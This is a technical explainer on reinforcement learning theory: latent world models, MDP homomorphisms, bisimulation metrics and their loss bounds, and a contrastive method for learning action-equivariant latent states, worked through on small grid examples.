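# Latent world models and MDP homomorphisms: what learned state representations preserve, and whether they can be inspected

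## Agents that learn a model of their environment

Some reinforcement-learning agents learn a latent world model, which turns observations into a compact internal state and predicts how each possible action will change that state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions in a game, a robot or a simulator, improves its choices using numerical rewards instead of labelled examples. An agent with a good world model can compare actions before taking one. Researchers disagree about what such a model has to get right, which matters in practice because it affects whether a person can inspect the model to find out what the agent expects to happen.

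### Decisions, returns and values

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from operations research in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

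A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return adds them up with less weight on the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discounted sum of rewards stays finite when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, even if the interaction never ends. Discounting also favours quick success. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and to 0.84 if it needs 17.

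The value of a state, Vπ(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows π from then on. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Its value function V∗ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, where the sum runs over all next states s′:

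V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

The bracketed term is the optimal Q-value of a in s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation replaces an infinite sum over future steps with a condition on single steps, and V∗ is the only function that satisfies it.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess V₀, substituting it into the right-hand side to get V₁, and repeating the process with each result. In a small example from Murphy, three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, form a column with a terminal state at each end, and the actions "up" and "down" move the agent one place. Entering the terminal state below s₃ gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Both terminal states have value 0 because the interaction ends there. Let γ be 0.9 and let V₀ be 0 everywhere.

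In the first sweep, moving down from s₃ gives a reward of 1, so V₁(s₃) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Moves from s₁ and s₂ give no reward and lead only to states whose value is still 0, so both stay at 0. In the second sweep, moving down from s₂ leads to a state whose value is now 1, so V₂(s₂) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. State s₁ stays at 0 because all its neighbours have value 0 in V₁.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Largest error |
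|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A third sweep brings the value of s₁ to 0.81, after which the values stop changing. The last column illustrates the general guarantee that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The final values also determine the policy. From s₂, "down" is worth 0.9 and "up" is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent goes down. With γ = 1, both actions would be worth 1, so the values would not favor the faster route.

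### Learning with and without a model

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards, and it updates the value of every state. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know those probabilities or rewards, and if it observes pixels, there are far too many possible images to list in a table.

Model-free agents get around the first difficulty by learning values or a policy directly. In Q-learning, each real step from s to s′ with reward r moves the estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is taken over the next action a′. The update uses the observed step in place of the transition probabilities. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. A model-free agent can estimate an action's value accurately without explicitly predicting what the action does.

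Model-based agents also predict the consequences of their actions. They estimate the transitions and rewards from experience, then use the estimates to plan. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the field into two steps, learning a model of the dynamics and integrating planning with learning and acting. On the three-state chain, an agent that has tried both actions in each state has seen all six transitions and can run value iteration to convergence without taking another action.

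The main advantage of learning a model is that the agent needs less experience. Murphy points out that Rainbow, a strong model-free method for Atari video games, uses millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, while people reach the same level in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. However, if the agent fits its model only once to a fixed dataset, the policy may lead into states that the data never covered, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Practical systems therefore alternate between improving the model, improving the policy and collecting new experience.

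### Encoders, transition models and rollouts

A latent world model lets an agent that observes images predict changes in a smaller internal description rather than predict the next image. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the model's two basic parts. The encoder φ maps the agent's observations and, if necessary, its past actions to a latent state zₜ, usually a vector of numbers. The transition model takes zₜ and an action aₜ and predicts the next latent state zₜ₊₁, either as one vector or as a probability distribution. Many systems add a reward predictor, which estimates the reward from the latent state and the action. These parts are typically neural networks, and developers often train them together.

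The wider term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu applies it to any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a world model has to predict how the world changes, so a reward or value function alone does not qualify.

The agent produces a rollout by applying the transition model repeatedly. It encodes its current situation once, picks an action, and predicts the next latent state. It then feeds that prediction back into the model with another action, and continues for as many steps as it needs. The model receives no new observations after the first, so an error in the second latent state becomes part of the input for the third. To estimate the value of a sequence of actions, the agent adds up the discounted rewards from the rollout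 and includes an estimated value for the last state.

Agents use rollouts in two ways. The first is to search for a good action each time they must choose one. The agent rolls out many candidate action sequences, scores them, and carries out only the first action of the best one. It then plans again from the new observation, which limits the harm from prediction errors. In the simplest version, the candidates are random. The number of possible sequences soon grows too large to try them all. With four actions and ten steps, there are more than a million, even if each action has only one possible outcome. MuZero, known for playing board games and Atari games, uses a tree search that mostly explores promising branches.

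The other use of the model is to train the policy. The agent runs its policy inside the model and applies ordinary model-free methods to the imagined experience. Dyna, a 1990 design, combined imagined steps with real ones, and the Dreamer agents train their policies on rollouts in latent space. After training, the agent doesn't need to search in order to act.

Murphy describes a trade-off between searching with the model and using it to train a policy. Search is slow, but a model learned from data without rewards can later be used with any reward function, which helps when the goal keeps changing. A trained policy acts quickly, but its quality depends on the model that generated its experience. Zhu warns that this dependence matters most for trajectories unlike the training data. Search also gives anyone inspecting the agent a predicted future for each action, whereas a trained policy gives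 only the action.

### Why one image is often not a full state

An MDP assumes that the agent observes the state, but a single image often doesn't show all of it. In the video game Pong, one frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Suppose the ball is 40 pixels from the left edge and moves 3 pixels per frame. In the next frame it will be at 43 if it is travelling right and at 37 if it is travelling left. An encoder that receives only the current image has to give both situations the same latent state, so no transition model can distinguish them. If the two directions are equally common, the single prediction with the smallest average squared error is 40, the ball's current position, which is wrong by 3 pixels every time. Adding the previous frame solves the problem, since positions of 37 and then 40 give both the ball's position and its velocity.

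This condition is formally called partial observability. The underlying state still changes as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. *The act of remembering* (2020) created the condition deliberately by giving its agents one frame at a time in Pong and in Seaquest, a submarine game, so that no observation showed which way objects were moving.

The simplest remedy is frame stacking, which treats the last few observations together as the state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) reports finding no Atari game that was still partially observable with four frames as input. Stacking fails when the agent needs information from before the earliest frame in the stack, such as a key it saw in another room. A recurrent network can retain information for longer because it computes each new latent state from the previous latent state, the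 last action and the new observation.

The same paper compared these remedies on Flickering Pong, a variant that obscures some of the game screens. A network with ten stacked frames developed filters that detected the ball's velocity, though perhaps less reliably than in ordinary Pong. A recurrent network that saw one frame at a time also combined information across frames, and the experimenters judged it a viable alternative to stacking.

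The ideal summary of the past is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible underlying states given everything observed so far. Computing it exactly is intractable in most sizable problems, so a trained encoder can only approximate it. Zhu cautions against confusing the latent state with the state of the environment, because the two need not correspond one-to-one. For example, a latent vector may encode a ball's velocity in one of its numbers, spread it over fifty, or omit it.

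### Collapse

If an encoder and a transition model are trained together only to make the predicted latent state match the encoding of the next observation, they can reach zero error without learning anything about the environment. The encoder can map every observation to the same vector c, and the transition model can output c whatever the action. Zhu uses this constant encoder to show that accurate latent prediction does not guarantee a meaningful representation. On the three-state chain, all three states would share one code, so nothing computed from that code could reflect that s₃ is worth 1 and s₁ only 0.81. This failure is called collapse. It can also be partial, in which case the encoder keeps features that are easy to predict and drops others that matter for the decision. The training objective therefore also has to encourage the encoder to represent different situations differently.

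### What a latent state should preserve

Researchers have proposed several ways to decide what a learned state should preserve. One is to preserve transitions and rewards, as MDP homomorphisms do by mapping an MDP to a simpler one that behaves in the same way. Other approaches train the model to reconstruct observations, to predict reward and value, or to predict its own future latent states with some safeguard against collapse.

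The choice of training objective determines what the latent state contains. If a lamp blinks beside the three-state chain without affecting the moves or the rewards, a model that has to reconstruct the whole picture must still encode the lamp. A homomorphism can discard it, and training on reward and value does not push the encoder to keep it. Such training may even allow the encoder to merge states where the actions lead to different outcomes, provided the values agree. A model that predicts its own latent states may well retain the lamp if it blinks regularly, because a regular signal is easy to predict.

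Murphy argues against reconstructing the full observation because a model may use its limited capacity on background pixels, where it can reduce the average error most, and miss a small moving object on which the task depends. Wang and colleagues point to a drawback of compact latent models, which can support efficient control but still hide the physical structure that a person would need for inspection or safety-critical use. Some researchers try to recover that structure after training by using probes, small models that predict a known quantity from the latent state. Others build structure, such as a symmetry of the environment, into the latent space from the start. A probe can recover a quantity only if the encoder kept it, and even a successful probe doesn't show whether the transition model uses that information in its predictions.

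## MDP homomorphisms and what they guarantee

An MDP homomorphism reduces a decision problem to a smaller one by grouping choices that have equivalent consequences, and it keeps only the transitions and rewards. Most of the theory concerns finite MDPs with known transition probabilities, for which researchers can prove how much reward an agent loses by planning in the smaller problem.

### Model minimization and bisimulation

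*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that shrinks an MDP by merging states. The algorithm computes a homogeneous partition, which divides the states into blocks so that, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. It starts from any partition and splits the blocks only as far as homogeneity requires. If the starting partition separates states with different rewards, each final block can serve as one state of a reduced MDP, and a solution to the reduced MDP also solves the original. Dean and Givan adapted the method from the minimization of finite automata. The algorithm can work from a compact description of the MDP without listing every state.

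*Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) illustrates the idea with a grid whose top row is all goal cells. Suppose the grid has four rows, and the starting partition separates the goal cells from the rest. Moving north from the second row leads to a goal, while moving north from the third or fourth row does not, so the second row becomes its own block. Moving north from the third row leads to that block, while moving north from the fourth does not, so those two rows separate as well. No further splits are needed because moving east or west never changes the row. A four-row grid of any width therefore shrinks to a column of four states.

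The equivalence behind this method is bisimulation. Two states s and u are bisimilar if, for every action a and every block X of bisimilar states:

R(s, a) = R(u, a) and Pr(X | s, a) = Pr(X | u, a)

Bisimilar states have the same optimal value. The definition compares each action in state s with the same action in state u, so it compares moving east only with moving east.

### Matching different actions

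This restriction prevents bisimulation from recognising many symmetries. Ravindran and Barto's main example is a grid that is symmetric about its northeast–southwest diagonal. Cells A and B are mirror images, and moving east from A matches moving north from B, since each move brings the agent one step closer to the goal G. A four-cell version is small enough to work through completely:

| | West | East |
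|---|---|---|
| **North** | A | G |
| **South** | C | B |

The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches G, where it stays and receives 0. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are −1 for A and B and −1.9 for C.

Bisimulation cannot merge A and B. Moving east costs 1 in both cells, but an agent in A reaches G, while an agent in B hits the wall and stays in B. G and B are not equivalent, since moves cost nothing in G and 1 in B. The other pairs of cells also fail the test, so Dean and Givan's method leaves all four cells separate. The larger grid is irreducible under their framework for the same reason.

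Ravindran and Barto's solution is to let the abstraction rename actions differently in different states. Their MDP homomorphism consists of a state map f and, for each state s, an action map gₛ. If p̄ and R̄ are the transition probabilities and rewards of the abstract MDP, the maps must satisfy two conditions for all s, a and s′:

p̄(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ p(s″ | s, a), summed over every s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

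R̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

Under the first condition, the probability of reaching an abstract state equals the total probability of reaching the original states that map to it. If the grid had a randomly blinking lamp like the one beside the three-state chain, f could merge the lamp-on and lamp-off versions of each cell, and the sum would add their probabilities. Under the second condition, matched actions have the same reward. The maps must also cover the whole abstract MDP, so that every abstract action corresponds to at least one real action.

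On the four-cell grid, f merges A and B, and the action maps are as follows:

| Abstract action | Actions in C | Actions in A | Actions in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | north, east | east | north |
| Back | none | south | west |
| Stay | south, west | north, west | east, south |

The abstract MDP is a chain of three states, C, {A, B} and G. It has 6 state–action pairs instead of 16, counting a single "stay" action at G. "Forward" leads from {A, B} to G at a cost of 1, and from C to {A, B}, whichever real action the agent uses. The mapping from real to abstract actions has to depend on the state, because east must mean "forward" in A and "stay" in B.

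When the transitions are deterministic, the first condition means that taking an action and then applying f gives the same abstract state as applying f and then taking the corresponding action in the abstract MDP. Some methods learn action-equivariant states by training a neural network with this property as an objective, and others build the symmetries into the latent space.

### Lifting a policy back to the original problem

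An agent that has solved the abstract MDP still needs to choose real actions. Lifting converts the abstract policy into a policy over real actions by dividing the probability of each abstract action equally among the real actions that map to it. The best abstract policy on the grid always chooses "forward". After lifting, the agent goes east from A and north from B, and from C it chooses north or east with probability ½ each. Any other split would work as well, but the equal split makes the lifted policy unique.

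Ravindran and Barto prove that a lifted optimal policy is optimal in the original MDP. They first show that every state–action pair has the same optimal Q-value as its image. The proof follows value iteration on both MDPs, starting from zero. After the first sweep, each Q-value is the immediate reward, which the second condition makes equal for matched pairs. If matched pairs agree after some number of sweeps, states in the same block have the same value, so the next update depends only on the probability of reaching each block, which the first condition preserves. The Q-values therefore agree after every sweep and in the limit.

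Any action that the lifted policy takes in s maps to an abstract action with the highest Q-value in f(s). Every action in s has the same Q-value as the abstract action it maps to, so no other action in s can be better.

The guarantee has limits even when the homomorphism is exact. If a policy goes east from A but keeps walking into the wall in B, the two merged cells have different values under that policy, and the abstract MDP cannot represent the difference. The abstraction also depends on the reward function. If the goal moves to A's cell, A and B no longer match and the agent needs a new abstraction, but a model learned without rewards would still work.

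Exact homomorphisms that simplify a whole problem are uncommon. In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto call the conditions very strict and say that they often yield only trivial reductions. In one of their examples, an agent must collect objects from five rooms and then reach a central corridor. The complete task has no useful homomorphism, but the subtask of taking the object and leaving the room is similar enough across the five rooms that one small abstract MDP can represent it in all of them.

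The same paper describes an easier search for problems whose states consist of separate variables. The method keeps the variables that affect the reward, then the variables that affect those, and so on. Its running time is polynomial in the number of variables, but it can only drop whole variables. In the grid, it would drop the lamp but not merge A and B, since the reward depends on both coordinates of the agent's position.

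### Approximate homomorphisms and the loss bound

Small differences in the environment can break an exact homomorphism. If moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and moving north with probability 0.8, and the agent stays in place when a move fails, A and B are no longer equivalent, although merging them still seems reasonable. *Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) handles such cases by giving each abstract action a weighted average of the transition probabilities and rewards of the real actions that map to it. With equal weights, "forward" succeeds with probability 0.85. If the agent learns from experience, the weights reflect how often it encounters each state–action pair.

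Averaging can make fixed features of the environment look random. Another of their examples is a navigation task with four nearly identical quadrants, which the abstraction merges into one. The original task is deterministic, but in the abstract map the agent can enter one region with probability ½ and another with probability ¾, because obstacles block these regions in some quadrants. The abstract model makes these moves look uncertain, although their outcomes depend entirely on which quadrant the agent is in.

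An optimal policy for an approximate image may not be optimal after lifting. Using earlier results by Whitt on approximating dynamic programs, Ravindran and Barto prove that the loss of value in any state is at most:

2/(1 − γ) × [ Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kₚ/2 ]

Besides the discount factor, the bound depends on three quantities:

- Kᵣ is the largest difference between the reward of a real state–action pair and the reward of its image.
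- Kₚ measures the error in the transition probabilities. For each real pair, it adds up the absolute differences from the abstract model over all abstract next states, and then takes the largest of these sums.
- δ is the highest reward in the abstract MDP minus the lowest.

Half of Kₚ is the largest amount of probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. Two abstract states can differ in value by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the second term in the brackets bounds how much one step of wrong transitions can distort a Q-value. The factor outside the brackets accounts for errors at every later step, and for a model that overestimates the value of a poor action while it underestimates the value of the best one.

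On the four-cell grid, suppose moving west succeeds as often as moving east, and moving south as often as moving north. The reward depends only on whether the agent is already at the goal, so Kᵣ = 0. Rewards range from −1 to 0, so δ = 1. Moving east from A succeeds with probability 0.9, but the model predicts 0.85. Its probabilities of success and of staying in place are each off by 0.05, so Kₚ = 0.1. The bound is 20 × 9 × 0.05 = 9 with γ = 0.9, and 4 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.2 with γ = 0.5.

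| γ | Bound on the loss | Largest loss possible with these rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 100 |

The last column is 1/(1 − γ), the total penalty for never reaching the goal. When the discount factor is above about 0.91, the bound is larger than any possible loss and so provides no information, because the transition term grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − γ). To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, Kₚ would have to be about 0.0001, so the model's success rates could be wrong by only 0.005 percentage points. Few models learned from data are likely to be that accurate. The theorem does not apply at γ = 1, and Ravindran and Barto note that one can construct examples with unbounded error.

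The actual loss on this grid is zero for every γ below 1. From C, the agent needs one successful move east and one successful move north, and their order doesn't affect the expected return. From A or B, the lifted policy moves the agent straight toward the goal. The abstract model's values are also within about 0.06 of the true ones at γ = 0.9. Ravindran and Barto explain that a policy can remain optimal despite errors in the values, because the agent only has to identify the best action in each state. A large bound is therefore weak evidence against an abstraction, and the agent's performance needs to be checked by other means.

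### Measuring the distance between states

Bisimulation gives a yes-or-no answer, so a tiny change in one probability can separate two states that were equivalent. Bisimulation metrics, which Ferns and colleagues introduced in 2004, measure how far apart the states are instead. The distance d satisfies:

d(s, u) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + γ W(p(· | s, a), p(· | u, a)) ]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where d(x, y) is the distance from state x to state y. The distance d between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and their optimal values differ by at most d.

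Because this metric also compares only actions with the same name, it can greatly exaggerate the difference between symmetric states. In the deterministic version of the four-cell grid, with γ = 0.9, the distance between B and G is 10, since an agent that keeps walking into the wall in B loses 1 unit of reward at every step and an agent in G loses none. Moving east takes an agent in A to G but leaves an agent in B where it is, so the distance between A and B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though their optimal values are identical.

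In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), Taylor, Precup and Panangaden define a metric that compares each action in one state with the most similar action in the other, rather than with the same action. The worst match in either direction determines the distance. They call the corresponding equivalence lax bisimulation and prove that two states satisfy it exactly when some MDP homomorphism merges them. The distance still bounds the difference in optimal value and is never larger than the ordinary bisimulation distance. Between A and B, it is 0 on the deterministic grid. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, it rises to about 0.99, while the true difference in value is about 0.12.

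*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes this kind of metric as a game between two players who start with a pair of states. The first player picks one of the states and an action there. The second picks an action in the other state to match it and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The first player receives the difference between the two rewards, and the game continues from the new pair. The distance between the starting states is the total discounted payoff when both players play optimally.

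The first player may choose any action, including one that no sensible policy would take. On the grid, the first player can start from A and G and repeatedly choose the action that walks into the wall in A. This gives a distance of 10, although the optimal values differ by only 1. Zurek and colleagues describe such metrics as overly pessimistic when the goal is to evaluate or improve a particular policy. Some later metrics therefore compare states under one fixed policy.

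Taylor and colleagues tested their metric on a cross-shaped environment with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. They merged states whose distance was below a threshold, which they halved for their own metric because its error bound for aggregation is twice as large. As they raised the threshold, the number of states left under their metric quickly fell to 6 or 7. The natural number is 7, one for the centre and one for each distance from it. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although these can behave quite differently.

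The metric also gives a tighter version of Ravindran and Barto's bound. The original formula treats all misplaced probability as if it went to the state with the most different value. Taylor and colleagues instead measure how different the confused next states are, so confusing two nearly equivalent states adds little to the bound. They recover the earlier result by replacing their distance with its worst-case value. The metric can take a lot of computation.

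Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, note that using the standard metric to compare an MDP with its aggregated version gives loose bounds, particularly for long horizons (large γ). They define a distance between states of two different MDPs and prove strictly tighter bounds for aggregation and policy transfer. Their metric requires both MDPs to use the same actions, so it doesn't cover the action relabelling that merges A and B.

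Without discounting (γ = 1), the usual definition fails because the equation for d can have infinitely many solutions. Zurek and colleagues instead define the distance as the value of their game, which is still unique but can be infinite. On the four-cell grid, for example, the player who keeps walking into the wall in A would collect an unlimited payoff against G. Zurek and colleagues identify properties of an MDP that keep the distances finite and prove error bounds for planning with merged states in undiscounted problems.

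### The difficulty of finding the smallest model

These guarantees apply once someone has found a suitable map. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one within a tolerance ε is NP-hard, even when the full table of transitions is available, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They offer an approximation algorithm and show that deciding whether two given MDPs are exactly equivalent takes polynomial time.

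Even-Dar and Mansour also argue for measuring the error in the transition probabilities by the sum of the differences, as Kₚ does, rather than by the largest single difference. Suppose a model gives 100 blocks equal probability of containing the next state, but only 50 of them are possible, all equally likely. Each probability is off by only 0.01, yet the model places half the probability on impossible blocks.

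### Abstractions that preserve less

The conditions for a homomorphism are sufficient but not necessary for good decisions. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) studies abstractions in which the next abstract state may depend on the agent's whole history. These abstractions merge state–action pairs that have similar optimal Q-values, regardless of where the actions lead. One example starts with two mirror-image cells, reverses the effects of "up" and "down" in one of them, and adjusts the rewards to keep the Q-values the same. Matched actions now lead in opposite directions, so the cells no longer have even approximately the same transitions, but the agent can still treat them as a single state.

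If the Q-values of merged pairs differ by at most ε, the optimal abstract policy loses at most 4ε/(1 − γ)² in value after lifting. This bound becomes loose over long horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4 at γ = 0.9, where the maximum return is 10, but 400 at γ = 0.99, where the maximum return is only 100.

Merging states only because they have similar optimal values does not give this guarantee. A and B both have optimal value −1, but if the agent merges them without renaming the actions and always goes east, it reaches the goal from A and stays stuck in B. At γ = 0.9, the value of B under this policy is −10. Majeed and Hutter point out that a deterministic policy derived from this kind of abstraction can be arbitrarily bad in the original problem.

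Merging by Q-value makes the abstraction smaller but its predictions less accurate. In the modified grid, the abstract transition for "up" is an average of moves in opposite directions, so it may not describe what happens in either cell. The agent can still choose well, but a person could not rely on the abstract model to tell where the agent expects to go.

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the conditions in another way. Each abstract state is a probability distribution over the original states, and its value is the corresponding weighted average of their values. If this relationship holds for every policy, optimal policies in the two problems correspond. There must be at least as many abstract states as linearly independent transition distributions. For example, if every transition distribution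 is a mixture of the same two distributions, two abstract states are enough.

The four-cell grid is a counterexample to Zhao and colleagues' claim that their condition is strictly weaker than the one for an MDP homomorphism. An agent on the deterministic grid can reach each of the four cells with certainty, so the rank is 4 and their condition requires four abstract states, while the homomorphism needs only three. The numbers differ because their condition has to hold for every policy, including those that act differently in A and B, while a homomorphism only has to support policies that treat merged states alike.

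Their experiments show a similar limitation. On tasks with 100 states, the exact method converged to the optimum when the number of abstract states equalled the rank, but with fewer it oscillated and did not always reach it. In a navigation task with four rooms, the rank equals the number of states, so the exact method gives no reduction. A second, approximate version uses half as many abstract states as the rank. On larger problems, with 3,600 to 6,400 states, it achieved better results than the other methods in the same wall-clock time on every task except the four-room one. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to fast matrix operations, so the results do not isolate the benefit of the abstraction.

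## Learning action-equivariant states with a contrastive loss

The algorithms in the previous section need a list of states and a model of their transitions, but an agent that observes images starts with neither. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) train neural networks to find a homomorphism from experience. They turn the definition of a homomorphism into a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and then plan with value iteration in the learned latent space.

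### The commuting condition and the loss

The method assumes a deterministic environment, so T(s, a) stands for the single state that follows s under action a. Let Z be the encoder, T̄ the transition model, R̄ the reward predictor and Āₛ the map from real to abstract actions in state s. The networks should satisfy two conditions:

Z(T(s, a)) = T̄(Z(s), Āₛ(a))

R(s, a) = R̄(Z(s), Āₛ(a))

Together, the two conditions are the deterministic version of Ravindran and Barto's definition. The first requires that encoding a state and then acting in latent space gives the same latent state as acting first and then encoding the result. Van der Pol and colleagues call a map that meets both conditions action-equivariant.

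The encoder outputs a latent state z, a vector of 50 numbers. The transition model adds a displacement to it, T̄ = z + Ā(z, a), where a small network computes Ā from the latent state and the action. An abstract action is therefore a displacement in latent space. For simplicity, the reward predictor takes only the latent state as input.

For each recorded step from s to s′ under action a, the loss adds three terms:

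- the transition error, d(Z(s′), z + Ā(z, a))
- the reward error, d(R(s), R̄(z))
- a penalty max(0, ε − d(Z(u), z + Ā(z, a))) for each of J other states u, sampled from the same trajectory

Here d is half the squared distance. The third term guards against collapse, which the reward term does little to prevent when rewards are rare. The sampled states u are called negatives, and the loss is contrastive because it pulls matching codes together and pushes negatives away. The penalty is a hinge function that is zero when a negative is at least ε away from the prediction, so the loss does not keep pushing codes apart indefinitely. The experiments use ε = 1.

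On the four-cell grid from the previous section, two numbers per cell are enough to bring the loss to zero. Place the codes at the corners of a square with sides of length √2:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | A = (0, √2) | G = (√2, √2) |
| **South** | C = (0, 0) | B = (√2, 0) |

Moving east from A adds (√2, 0), which gives the code of G exactly. Moving north from A hits the wall and adds (0, 0). Neighbouring cells are d = 1 apart and diagonal cells are d = 2 apart, so a negative is penalised only if it is the true next state. The codes form a small map of the room, although the only geometric information in the loss is which actions lead where.

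### From the latent space to a plan

Value iteration needs a finite set of states, but the latent space is continuous. Van der Pol and colleagues therefore build an abstract MDP in several steps after training.

They sample 1,024 states from the recorded experience, encode them and remove duplicates. The remaining codes become the abstract states. To find where action a leads from code zᵢ, the method computes the predicted code zᵢ + Ā(zᵢ, a) and compares it with every abstract state zⱼ. A softmax turns the distances into probabilities:

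T̂(j | i, a) = exp(−d(zⱼ, zᵢ + Ā(zᵢ, a))/τ) / Σₖ exp(−d(zₖ, zᵢ + Ā(zᵢ, a))/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the nearest code. For the move east from A, the predicted code coincides with G's and is at distance 1 from those of A and B and distance 2 from C's. With τ = 0.1, G gets a probability of 0.9999. With τ = 1, it gets only 0.53, so the planner would treat a deterministic move as uncertain. The experimenters chose τ for each planning method by testing several values on the training goals.

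The user can specify a goal with an image of the desired situation. The agent encodes this image, assigns a reward of 1 to the matching abstract state and 0 to all others, and runs value iteration with γ = 0.9. A new goal requires another run of value iteration but no further training.

When the agent meets a state that is not among the samples, it encodes the state and averages the Q-values of the abstract states, weighting nearer ones more. It then takes the action with the highest average Q-value. The weights come from another softmax, whose temperature is so low in the experiments that the agent effectively uses the Q-values of the nearest abstract state.

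### What zero loss guarantees

Van der Pol and colleagues prove that the learned maps form an MDP homomorphism as the loss tends to zero. The theorem assumes a deterministic MDP, training data that contain every state–action pair, an exhaustive sample of abstract states, and τ far below both 1 and ε.

In the proof, as the transition error vanishes, the true next state gets very close to the prediction, so its exponential in the softmax is close to 1. As the hinge penalty vanishes, every negative lies at least ε away, and because τ is much smaller than ε, its exponential is close to 0. The abstract transition therefore has probability 1 where the real one does. The reward error also vanishes, which gives the other condition.

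However, by the same argument, the loss limits how much the map can compress. Suppose every state other than the true next state s′ serves as a negative. At zero loss, the prediction equals Z(s′), and every other state's code is at least ε away from it. Every state that the agent can reach in one step from some state therefore has its own code, and the homomorphism does little more than relabel the original states.

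On the four-cell grid, this rules out the three-state chain that made the abstraction useful. If the encoder merged A and B, the move north from C would predict their shared code, and using B as a negative sample would incur the full penalty of 1, so the loss penalises a correct homomorphism. The learned map can still merge actions, since the two moves that hit a wall in A have the same displacement. This reduces the 16 state–action pairs to 10, compared with 6 in the smallest abstract MDP.

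The action network is another obstacle to merging A and B. An exact homomorphism can rename actions according to the real state, but the action network receives only the code z. If A and B share a code, the network must assign the same displacement to east in both, although east leads to G from one and into a wall from the other. Even without negatives, then, an encoder with zero loss can merge only states in which actions of the same name have equivalent effects. These are bisimilar states, the narrower class that Dean and Givan's algorithm finds.

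The authors note that the loss will not quite reach zero in practice, because uniform sampling sometimes picks the true next state as a negative. In the four-cell grid, a perfect model still has an average penalty of 0.25 per negative if each cell is equally likely to be the negative. They suggest refining the sampling and leave clustering states to future work. Early attempts to learn the abstract states during training, instead of sampling them afterwards, were unstable.

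Sampling negatives within a trajectory allows some compression. The loss pushes two states apart only if they occur in the same trajectory, so states that never do may share a code if they behave alike. But no term in the loss encourages the encoder to merge them. The code would also include the state of a lamp that blinks regularly beside the grid, because the lamp-on and lamp-off versions of a cell occur in the same trajectory and the transition model can predict which comes next.

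A code that keeps all reachable states apart is less compressed than the three-state chain, but it can represent any of those states as a goal. The chain works only while the goal stays at G.

### Experiments on small deterministic tasks

The main experiments test this ability to change goals. In the object-collection task, the agent sees a 48 × 48 image of a room, with a separate channel for each object and for the agent. It must pick up a key and deliver it to one of the four corners. In a harder version, the room also contains an envelope. Training uses the key as the target, while in testing the agent must deliver a randomly chosen object to a randomly chosen corner. An episode stops after 100 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

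All the planning methods learned from 1,000 trajectories of random actions. One comparison method, modelled on an earlier "world models" design, first trains an auto-encoder to compress and reconstruct each image, then fits a transition model to the fixed codes. Another trains the auto-encoder and the transition model together. A third uses the loss described above without negatives. The model-free agent received the goal image as input and learned from more than five times as many steps. The experimenters discarded its runs that failed to converge on the training goals, which favours it in the comparison.

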